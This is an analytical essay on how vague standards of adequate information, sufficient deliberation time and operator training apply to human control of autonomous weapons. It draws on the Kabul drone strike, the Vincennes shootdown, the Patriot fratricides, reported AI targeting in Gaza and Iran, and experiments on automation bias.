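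The experiment in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) paired each participant with an AI agent in a game about finding targets and weapons. Each participant answered 48 SAGAT questions over 12 surveys, or four per survey, and the paper lists four items: the location and health of the human and the agent. All four concern perception. The experimenters tested understanding of the agent separately, with a three-question quiz on what it would do in a given situation. For an autonomous weapon, the quiz would matter more, but three questions are too few to distinguish a good grasp of the machine from lucky guesses. A contractor could report 48 questions per operator without showing that any operator understood the weapon.

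Researchers are also looking for ways to avoid the freeze. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley (2025), recorded the brain's electrical activity in 29 people and used near-infrared light to monitor the brains of 24. Eighteen people had both measurements. If such signals prove reliable, testers could follow awareness through a whole mission. But a signal of low awareness would probably not reveal which fact the operator had got wrong, and a confident mistake about a truck might not show up at all.

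### The white Corolla

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The drone was not an autonomous weapon, and people chose the target and fired the missile. They had watched the target for eight hours, far longer than most operators of an autonomous weapon could expect to. The case is therefore a test of how much it helps operators to have plenty of information.

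CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of a press briefing, gives the military's timeline. Three days before the strike, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and a large number of Afghans. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of them contradictory, in which a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. At 8:52 in the morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to the local branch of Islamic State. As many as six drones were watching the compound, and the military followed the car as it carried men and bags around the city. In the afternoon, the military saw men load the car with what it took to be explosives. At 4:53, when the car was parked in a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, the military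 fired one Hellfire missile at it.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His full report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it. He found that nobody had broken the law, but that there had been execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, which is people's tendency to read new evidence as support for what they already believe.

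Some of the failures were perceptual. The strike cell, the team that ran the operation, reported two men in the courtyard and no one else. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a careful study of the video shows a child at the compound two minutes before launch. Just Security reports that Said insisted this was "100 percent not obvious". Extracts from Central Command's investigation, published by Airwars (2023), mention trees and a courtyard overhang that limited the view.

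Other facts did not get through before the strike. The teams operating the drones could send extra context to the strike cell only through a chat system. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts working elsewhere had signs that children were present but could not deliver the warning in time. One participant learned about the hidden civilians roughly 25 minutes after the strike, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

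The worst errors were in comprehension. The watchers saw the car, the bag and the containers correctly but misunderstood all three. A laptop bag changing hands looked sinister because the airport bomber had used one. One official told Central Command's investigators that the driver's care in loading the car had added to the suspicion of him. The stop at the aid group's office could have corrected the misunderstanding, but the strike cell did not know what the building was. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said thought the intelligence itself was probably sound and the mistake was linking it to one particular house and car.

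Eight hours of watching can make this worse. The strength of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false. If, for illustration, a bomber would load containers into a car on 90% of such days and an aid worker on 60%, the ratio is 1.5, so seeing it should raise the odds of a threat by half. Ten such observations would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, if they were independent. But one ordinary working day explains all ten, so the other nine may add little to the first. An analyst who treats them as independent becomes more certain every hour while learning little.

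So what would "adequate" have required in Kabul? More hours overhead would probably not have helped. A designer could have done more with a few specific requirements:

- The map marks every known aid office, clinic and school, and raises an alert when a suspect stops at one.
- The display shows the parts of the courtyard that no camera can see as unknown, so that they do not look empty.
- A warning about civilians from any analyst reaches the person who can stop the strike within ten seconds (an illustrative figure).

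Testers could check all of these. They could also freeze a simulation of the day and ask the strike cell what else could explain the containers. These steps would not have guaranteed that someone thought of water. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians.

Requirements written after a disaster tend to fit that disaster, and stricter ones can delay a strike that is needed. If the car had held a bomb, a team waiting for a clear view of the courtyard might have let it reach the crowds at the airport. In the same briefing, McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike" and that his forces had been under "extreme time pressure", and both descriptions are defensible.

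### Information reasonably available at the time

Many military lawyers would answer that IHL already provides a standard. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what came out later. Britain and several other states said so in declarations when they ratified Additional Protocol I. On this view, "adequate information" means the information a reasonable commander would have had and used in those circumstances.

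The reply deserves to be taken seriously, because the standard is fairer than judging in hindsight and stricter than it first looks. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so a commander can't escape blame by declining to look. The standard also adapts to circumstances, which a fixed number could not do. A patrol under fire can get far less information than a headquarters planning next week's bombing, and the law requires more of the headquarters.

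Said reasoned this way in the review, calling the use of the rules of engagement understandable "based on the information available at the time" and finding no violation. That may well be the right verdict on the people in the strike cell, but it leaves open what their equipment should have shown them. According to the press reports, the government had signs of children in the courtyard that the strike cell did not have, so whether the warning was available depends on whose knowledge counts. The child was visible on the video, but only to someone looking for a child. A designer has to decide how visible to make a small figure under a tree before a lawyer can judge whether a reasonable officer would have noticed it.

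The rules of engagement were no more precise. They reportedly required "reasonable certainty" about the target and about the absence of civilians, whereas many other American strikes required "near certainty". "Near certainty" is plainly meant to be stricter, but neither phrase specifies a percentage or how to calculate one.

There is also a circularity, because the information available to a commander depends largely on what the designer built. Suppose that one weapon sends its commander a new image every second and another relies on a photograph taken 20 minutes before launch. A family walks into the target area five minutes before the attack. The first commander sees them and calls off the attack. The second cannot know they are there, acts reasonably on the photograph, and kills them, perhaps without breaking any rule. If the legal standard for judging commanders were also used to judge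 their equipment, both weapons would count as providing adequate information, and the commander who was shown less would have less to answer for.

The rule of precautions closes part of this gap. A commander who has both weapons may have to use the more expensive one, and a commander with a spare drone may have to use it to take another look. But the rule requires only what is feasible, and less is feasible for a force that has bought only the cheaper weapon. A legal reviewer could object before the purchase, but would need to decide how old a picture may be before an attack of that kind, and the phrase "reasonably available" doesn't set a limit.

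Designers also influence decisions through what they make prominent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) observes that software that merges sensor data into a single picture for commanders can affect their decisions even if it recommends nothing. In Kabul, a label on the map identifying the aid office could have had such an effect. The people who built the map and supplied its data were responsible for deciding whether to include that label, months or years before any commander's conduct came into question.

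## Sufficient time for deliberation: time available and time needed

Operators need time to take in what a display shows, question it and decide. Whether they have enough depends on how much time the situation allows and how much they need. For a weapon that defends against incoming threats, engineers can calculate the time available from ranges and speeds, but they can find the time needed only by timing people as they make these decisions.

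### How much time a threat leaves

Suppose that a ship's crew must decide whether to shoot at an approaching object. They can't start until the radar detects it, and they must finish while an interceptor can still stop it. The system uses up part of that interval processing the radar signal and putting a track on the screen. If several objects arrive together, the operator has to divide the rest among them. The time available for each decision is therefore:

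time available = [(detection range − latest launch range) / closing speed − processing delay] / number of simultaneous decisions

The latest launch range is the object's distance at the last moment when launching an interceptor would still work. In a hypothetical case, the radar detects objects at 24 kilometres, the latest launch range is 9 kilometres, and the delay is 10 seconds.

| Threat (illustrative) | Time to cross the 15 km | Left after the delay | Per decision |
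|---|---|---|---|
| One object at 300 m/s | 50 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Four objects at 300 m/s | 50 s | 40 s | 10 s |
| One object at 900 m/s | 16.7 s | 6.7 s | 6.7 s |

Four objects at 900 metres a second would leave an operator about 1.7 seconds for each, which is too short for deliberation. Dividing the time equally is only an approximation, because an operator may dismiss one object at a glance and spend longer on the others, but also loses time switching between them. Singapore has raised air defence as an objection in the Geneva talks.

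The delay matters most against fast threats. Cutting it from 10 seconds to 5 gives the operator an eighth more time against the slow object and three quarters more against the fast one. Automation can therefore increase the time people have as well as reduce it. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general who credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. But a designer can also shorten the delay by removing a check that would have caught a mistake.

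### How much time people need

The time needed to decide varies by person and by case, so it is a distribution. Often most decisions are quick and a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If, for illustration, the median is 20 seconds and the 95th percentile is 60 seconds, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(60/20)/1.645, or about 0.668. The share of decisions finished within t seconds is then Φ(ln(t/20)/0.668), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

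With these figures, operators finish about 85% of decisions within 40 seconds, 15% within 10 seconds and 5% within 6.7 seconds. So 40 seconds is more than enough if "sufficient" means enough for the median decision, but too little if it means enough for 95% of decisions.

Choosing the percentile also sets the radar's minimum detection range, which is the latest launch range plus the closing speed multiplied by the sum of the decision time and the delay.

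| Share of decisions that must finish | Time needed | Detection range at 300 m/s | Detection range at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 s | 18 km | 36 km |
| 90% | 47 s | 26 km | 60 km |
| 95% | 60 s | 30 km | 72 km |
| 99% | 95 s | 40 km | 103 km |

A state can't always buy the radar range it needs. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the sea until it is about 30 kilometres from a radar mounted 25 metres up. At 900 metres a second, that leaves about 13 seconds to decide in this example, which is enough for 27% of decisions. A state that required enough time for 95% of decisions would have to use an airborne radar, let the weapon fire by itself within limits that people had set beforehand, or accept that some missiles would get through.

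These percentages cover all the decisions people finish, including bad ones. In laboratory experiments on simple choices, such as which way a cloud of dots is drifting, people generally make more mistakes when the experimenter hurries them. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. In a simple model of it, a person adds up noisy evidence over time. The evidence grows in proportion to time, but the noise grows only with the square root of time, so the ratio of evidence to noise also grows with the square root of time. If someone is right 80% of the time after 10 seconds (an illustrative figure), the model predicts 88% after 20 seconds and 95% after 40.

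In that model, facing four threats instead of one raises the operator's error rate from one in 20 to one in five. Judging dots in a quiet room is very different from identifying aircraft in a battle, so the numbers for a real weapon have to come from its own operators. The model also assumes that new evidence keeps arriving and that it favours the correct answer on average. If the system has mislabelled the object, looking at the label for another 30 seconds won't help the operator.

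Time pressure can also push people into the automatic reasoning that Sharkey described. In the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Elke Schwarz expects this to get worse as weapons become faster and more autonomous. She thinks training and experience with a particular system might overcome it, but doubts that operators can form a good enough mental picture of an AI system to know when it is failing. Her argument is based on general psychology rather than timed trials with weapon crews, so it gives designers a reason to run such trials but doesn't establish how many seconds operators need.

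A useful requirement would therefore count decisions that are both correct and on time. If operators finish 85% of decisions within 40 seconds and get 95% of those right, they decide correctly and on time in 81% of cases. The designer also has to choose what the weapon does in the 15% of cases where the operator hasn't finished. Holding fire does little harm when the target is a parked truck, but it may get a ship's crew killed when the ship is under attack.

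### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew, who identify them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the region, so the military was investigating itself, but the tapes let him contradict what the crew remembered.

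The airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, and flew towards the Vincennes. The ship was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats, and one of its two guns had jammed. To aim the other gun, the ship turned at full rudder at 30 knots, causing equipment to fall in the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield.

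| Moment from which the clock runs | Time until the captain decided to fire |
|---|---|
| Radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 km) away | 7 min 5 s |
| Captain learns of a possible threat | About 3 min 40 s |
| Aircraft comes within about 10 nautical miles (19 km) | Under a minute |
| Crew member first reports that it is descending | 20 to 30 s |

The first two rows show that the time-budget formula can mislead if the tester starts the clock at detection. The aircraft covered 37 nautical miles between detection and the decision, which took seven minutes at its average speed. The captain knew about it for roughly half that time, and spent most of that half dealing with the boats. This would have met a rule giving the commander at least three minutes, but if the three minutes had to follow the last important piece of information, the time would have been far too short.

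Throughout, Aegis correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending an identification code that airliners use, although military aircraft can send it too. The crew believed it was a diving F-14. One operator had briefly picked up a military identification signal and linked it to the airliner. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left the equipment's search window over the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. After that, another crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort new data to fit the scenario they expect.

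About three minutes before the decision, an officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. The captain of USS Sides, another American ship 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft no threat, though he had less reason for alarm because it was not heading for his ship.

More time might have helped, but the crew did not make the most valuable check in the time they had. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the console in front of the officer advising the captain on air threats would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer relied on his colleagues instead, and said he had no reason to doubt them. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended considering a display that could, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman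 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the navy to look at adding the words "ascending" or "descending". Either change would have reduced the time needed, which a designer can do even when the time available is fixed.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked and the captain had almost no time to resolve the remaining doubts. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system, but that he had acted prudently given what he was told. The inquiry blamed compressed time and stress, and found no culpable conduct. Crist also suggested measuring how overload and stress affect crews in simulated battles. Such a programme could have produced the distribution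 of decision times needed to define a word like "sufficient".

### When the schedule sets the clock

When an army works through a list of stationary targets, such as houses or parked trucks, commanders decide how many to strike, how soon, and how many people check them. The average time for each check is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. A commander can lengthen it by adding reviewers, shortening the list or delaying the strikes.

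The best-known allegation about review times comes from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to confirm that the person was male, and called the staff a "rubber stamp". According to Fortune (2024), the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the sources said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and checking the person's sex would catch only the women among them.

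People approved and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. The 20-second figure is an unnamed officer's recollection, not a measurement, and Fortune could not verify the accounts. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, as quoted in The Conversation. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the IDF also described the systems as tools for managing intelligence. The IDF said what analysts must do but not how long they took. This does not directly contradict the allegation, because an analyst can make an independent examination in 20 seconds if nobody has specified what it includes.

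At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work. At half an hour each (an illustrative figure), it takes 18,500 hours, which a hundred analysts working eight hours a day could finish in about 23 days. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) accepts that such lists could be a useful starting point if enough analysts examined every name, and argues that the legal problem lies in what happens after the machine's first pass. If the reports are accurate, the haste was a choice. RUSI thinks the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. More time per name would do little to reduce automation bias.

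American forces worked through targets even faster in Iran, where Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Brennan gives a total of more than 13,000 after 38 days. Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) quotes the lawyer Jessica Dorsey, who pointed out that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit its first 2,000 targets, a number the Americans reached in Iran in four days.

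A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that interval does not measure how long anyone spent on a target. If 50 teams (an illustrative number) had shared the work around the clock, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target it handled. Analysts had also prepared some of the targets years earlier. The official figures don't give the time a person spent examining a target either. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours.

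Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls the idea that humans have dropped out of the process a misunderstanding. A Central Command spokesman told Manson that AI did the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. This argument is reasonable, because an analyst who spends an hour less sorting images could use that hour to check the target.

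Whether the analyst gets the hour depends on how commanders use the time they save, and the Pentagon has often sought to use it to act faster. ATLAS, an American programme for armoured vehicles, aimed to let crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand, according to Schwarz in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that forces are using current systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time, and said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. She said AI had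 cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

The clearest evidence of haste in Iran is a strike on a building that had stood in the same place for years. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International put the total at 156. The school and the base had shared a compound in 2013, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes a July 2026 CNN report that the targeting system carried warnings that some records were out of date. Three people familiar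 with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason. An analyst had recorded the change at the site in a separate tool, but the note never reached the official database.

An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reported that human reviewers would have checked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike but, without newer images to compare, would have had little reason to doubt that it was military. In this account the reviewers lacked information, whereas in CNN's they or their commanders had a warning and chose not to wait. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources. The White House told CNN that the United States does not target civilians and that the investigation was continuing. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence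 review into Iran school strike* reported that the inquiry, begun in March, had not released its results.

If CNN's sources are right, even a few more days could have helped analysts. They had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached every fixed site when the strikes began, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order made sense for protecting American forces from missile launchers that might move, but it left the oldest information on fixed sites, which could most easily have been struck later.

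### Deciding before activation

When a weapon must fire within seconds, people can deliberate beforehand. Ships' guns such as Phalanx detect, evaluate and shoot at incoming missiles within seconds, and Schwarz notes that an operator can hardly control them once they are on. But a captain can spend hours beforehand deciding when to switch the gun on, in which directions it may fire and how fast an object must be moving to count as a missile. Some researchers propose formal advance control directives, in which commanders record such choices for moments when they will be unable to make them. A rule that counted none of this earlier deliberation would outlaw such guns, which few navies would accept.

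A commander who deliberates in advance judges a class of cases without seeing the one that will arise, and that judgement becomes less reliable as time passes. If, for illustration, the chance of something important changing in the target area, such as a family arriving, is 1% in each minute, the chance that the commander's information is still accurate after t minutes is 0.99^t. That is 90% after 10 minutes, 55% after an hour and under 1% after eight hours. On an empty stretch of sea where the chance of change is 0.01% a minute, it is still 95% after eight hours. The same hour of planning can therefore justify running a weapon all day in one place but for only a few minutes in another. In Minab the information was about ten years old, and no amount of thought about the compound as it was in 2013 would have revealed the fence.

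IHL also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Without monitoring after activation, operators cannot notice either problem. A designer can add a live feed and an abort command, but the operator still needs enough time between the change in circumstances and the strike to notice the change, understand it and send the command.

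The captain of Vincennes revised an earlier decision. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, his ship announced that it would engage at 20 unless the aircraft turned. At 20 he held fire, partly because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he expected from an attacker. A weapon programmed with the first decision would have launched about a minute and a half earlier than he did. The delay gave the crew that much more time to discover their mistake, and during that time they began reporting that the aircraft was descending.

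## Properly trained operators: hours, competence and trust in the machine

The crew member on the Vincennes who kept reporting that the airliner was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. More time or better information does little good if the operator misreads the display, so policies on autonomous weapons also ask for training. The Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*). "Sufficiently" is another vague qualifier, and "trained" can mean at least five things.

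| What "trained" may mean | What an auditor would check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hours attended | The attendance list | Whether anyone learned anything |
| A certificate | The certificate and the syllabus | Whether the exam resembled the job |
| Shown skill | Scores on realistic cases | Whether the operator could still do it next year |
| Skill kept over time | Scores on repeat tests at intervals | Whether the machine has changed since |
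| Knowing when the machine is wrong | The share of its errors that the operator catches, and the share of its correct outputs that the operator accepts | How the operator handles errors that nobody thought to include |

Hours and certificates are easy to audit, but the audit shows only that a course exists, as with the training clause of Directive 3000.09. The main job of an autonomous weapon's operator is often to notice the machine's rare mistakes, and a trainee can sit through a long course without seeing one.

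A requirement that operators notice a machine's mistakes needs two pass marks, one for wrong outputs caught and another for correct outputs accepted. Suppose a machine labels 100 objects and gets five wrong. An operator who approves every label is right 95% of the time without catching any errors, and an examiner who looked only at the overall score would pass them. A pass mark for errors caught would not be enough on its own, because an operator who rejects every label catches all five errors but also rejects 95 correct labels.

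### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of how this automation affected the crews. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded air where it can more easily misidentify what it detects.

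During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a second check before firing.

The standby rule contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F-18.

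An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer, who had either not known or had forgotten what the order would do. Hawley thought this unfair, because in both cases the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Training before the war had concentrated on getting crews certified for the duty roster, so an auditor who visited the batteries in early 2003 would probably have found their certificates in order. The board itself criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

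The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance separately and also found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. The board thought this training would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace.

Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, even a very accurate system could raise a large share of false alarms. Suppose the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and recognised all nine real missiles. It would classify 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, but it would also raise about four false alarms, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. In the war itself, by Hawley's count, two of 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned only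 that the system was highly reliable, which was true, would have trusted its alarms too much.

Training was one of several causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and the links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair the identification system, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improve situation awareness across its air defences, and give operators more oversight and control of the battery's main actions. It also credited Patriot with doing its main job: the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

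The Army made some of the changes reviewers wanted. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in the training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, it did not lengthen the training substantially, and crews still moved to other posts before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in later operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests crews had learned to recognise the accidents of 2003 better than errors they had never seen.

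Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a paper drafted in 1992, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the Defense Science Board's findings support his point about trust. He also reports that air defence systems had to remain under "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, though nobody ever clearly defined the phrase. Developers and users said they met the requirement even when control meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise such a weapon.

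### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Psychologists call the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. A Patriot crew that lets the battery fire at a misclassified aircraft makes a commission error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can erode a user's meaningful control of an AI system, even though the user is nominally in charge.

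Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid sometimes wasn't. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

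| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score by five points, but the students who had it did far worse on the events it missed. A buyer who looked only at the average would not see this weakness. For a weapon, the gain is not worth the weakness if the enemy can find out which scenes confuse the machine, because human checking is weakest in those scenes.

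The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Almost all of them knew that it made mistakes, yet nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions. A lecture on the aid's error rate would not have helped, because their difficulty was spotting the errors while they were busy with the joystick. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, and no lives were at stake.

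Professionals do better, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong.

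### How much training has helped

Skitka's second experiment tested training directly. The 144 students used the same simulator, alone or in pairs, with an aid that failed in the same two ways. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and another that they must. They told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

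| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must check", plus an explanation of the bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Explaining the bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. The order to check, by itself, made no statistically reliable difference, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of the measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because checking is harder to remember when nothing on the screen prompts it.

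The students began the test right after the training and a five-minute practice session, and Skitka reports no follow-up, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last a week. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the wider research, concludes that the bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two findings are compatible, since training that lowers the share of wrong instructions people follow from 64% to 43% reduces the bias without eliminating it.

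General education about AI has a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

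People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% among those who knew most. A short course that moved complete beginners to the middle might therefore make them rely on the machine more. This is a guess, because the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone in AI and retest them. The 16% is also shaky because it comes from a fitted curve with little data at the top. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

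These percentages measure all reliance, including sensible reliance. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, little better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, now working with Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same task to 236 of the academy's cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

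This is encouraging, and it's the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Cadets also rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, whereas the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

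But the experiment can't show that training made the difference, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim that it does. West Point selects its students, and the cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets made only 20 commission errors, so a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably. The design couldn't detect omission errors, the kind that training did not reduce in Skitka's experiment. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought the results showed a way forward.

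The cadets were no more willing than the public to accept good advice. By the published count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of cases, though that figure is probably too high for both. The 516 cadet cases are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change. Still, the difference between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice matters for training. The Vincennes's combat system was tracking the airliner correctly, but the crew believed otherwise. A course that only taught people to doubt machines could prevent another Patriot accident but make a mistake like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

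These aircraft experiments may also make participants look better than they would with an ordinary display, because they had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. Many displays show the machine's label first, so operators never form an independent view that the label could contradict. If there is time, a designer could hide the label until the operator has answered, as the experiments did.

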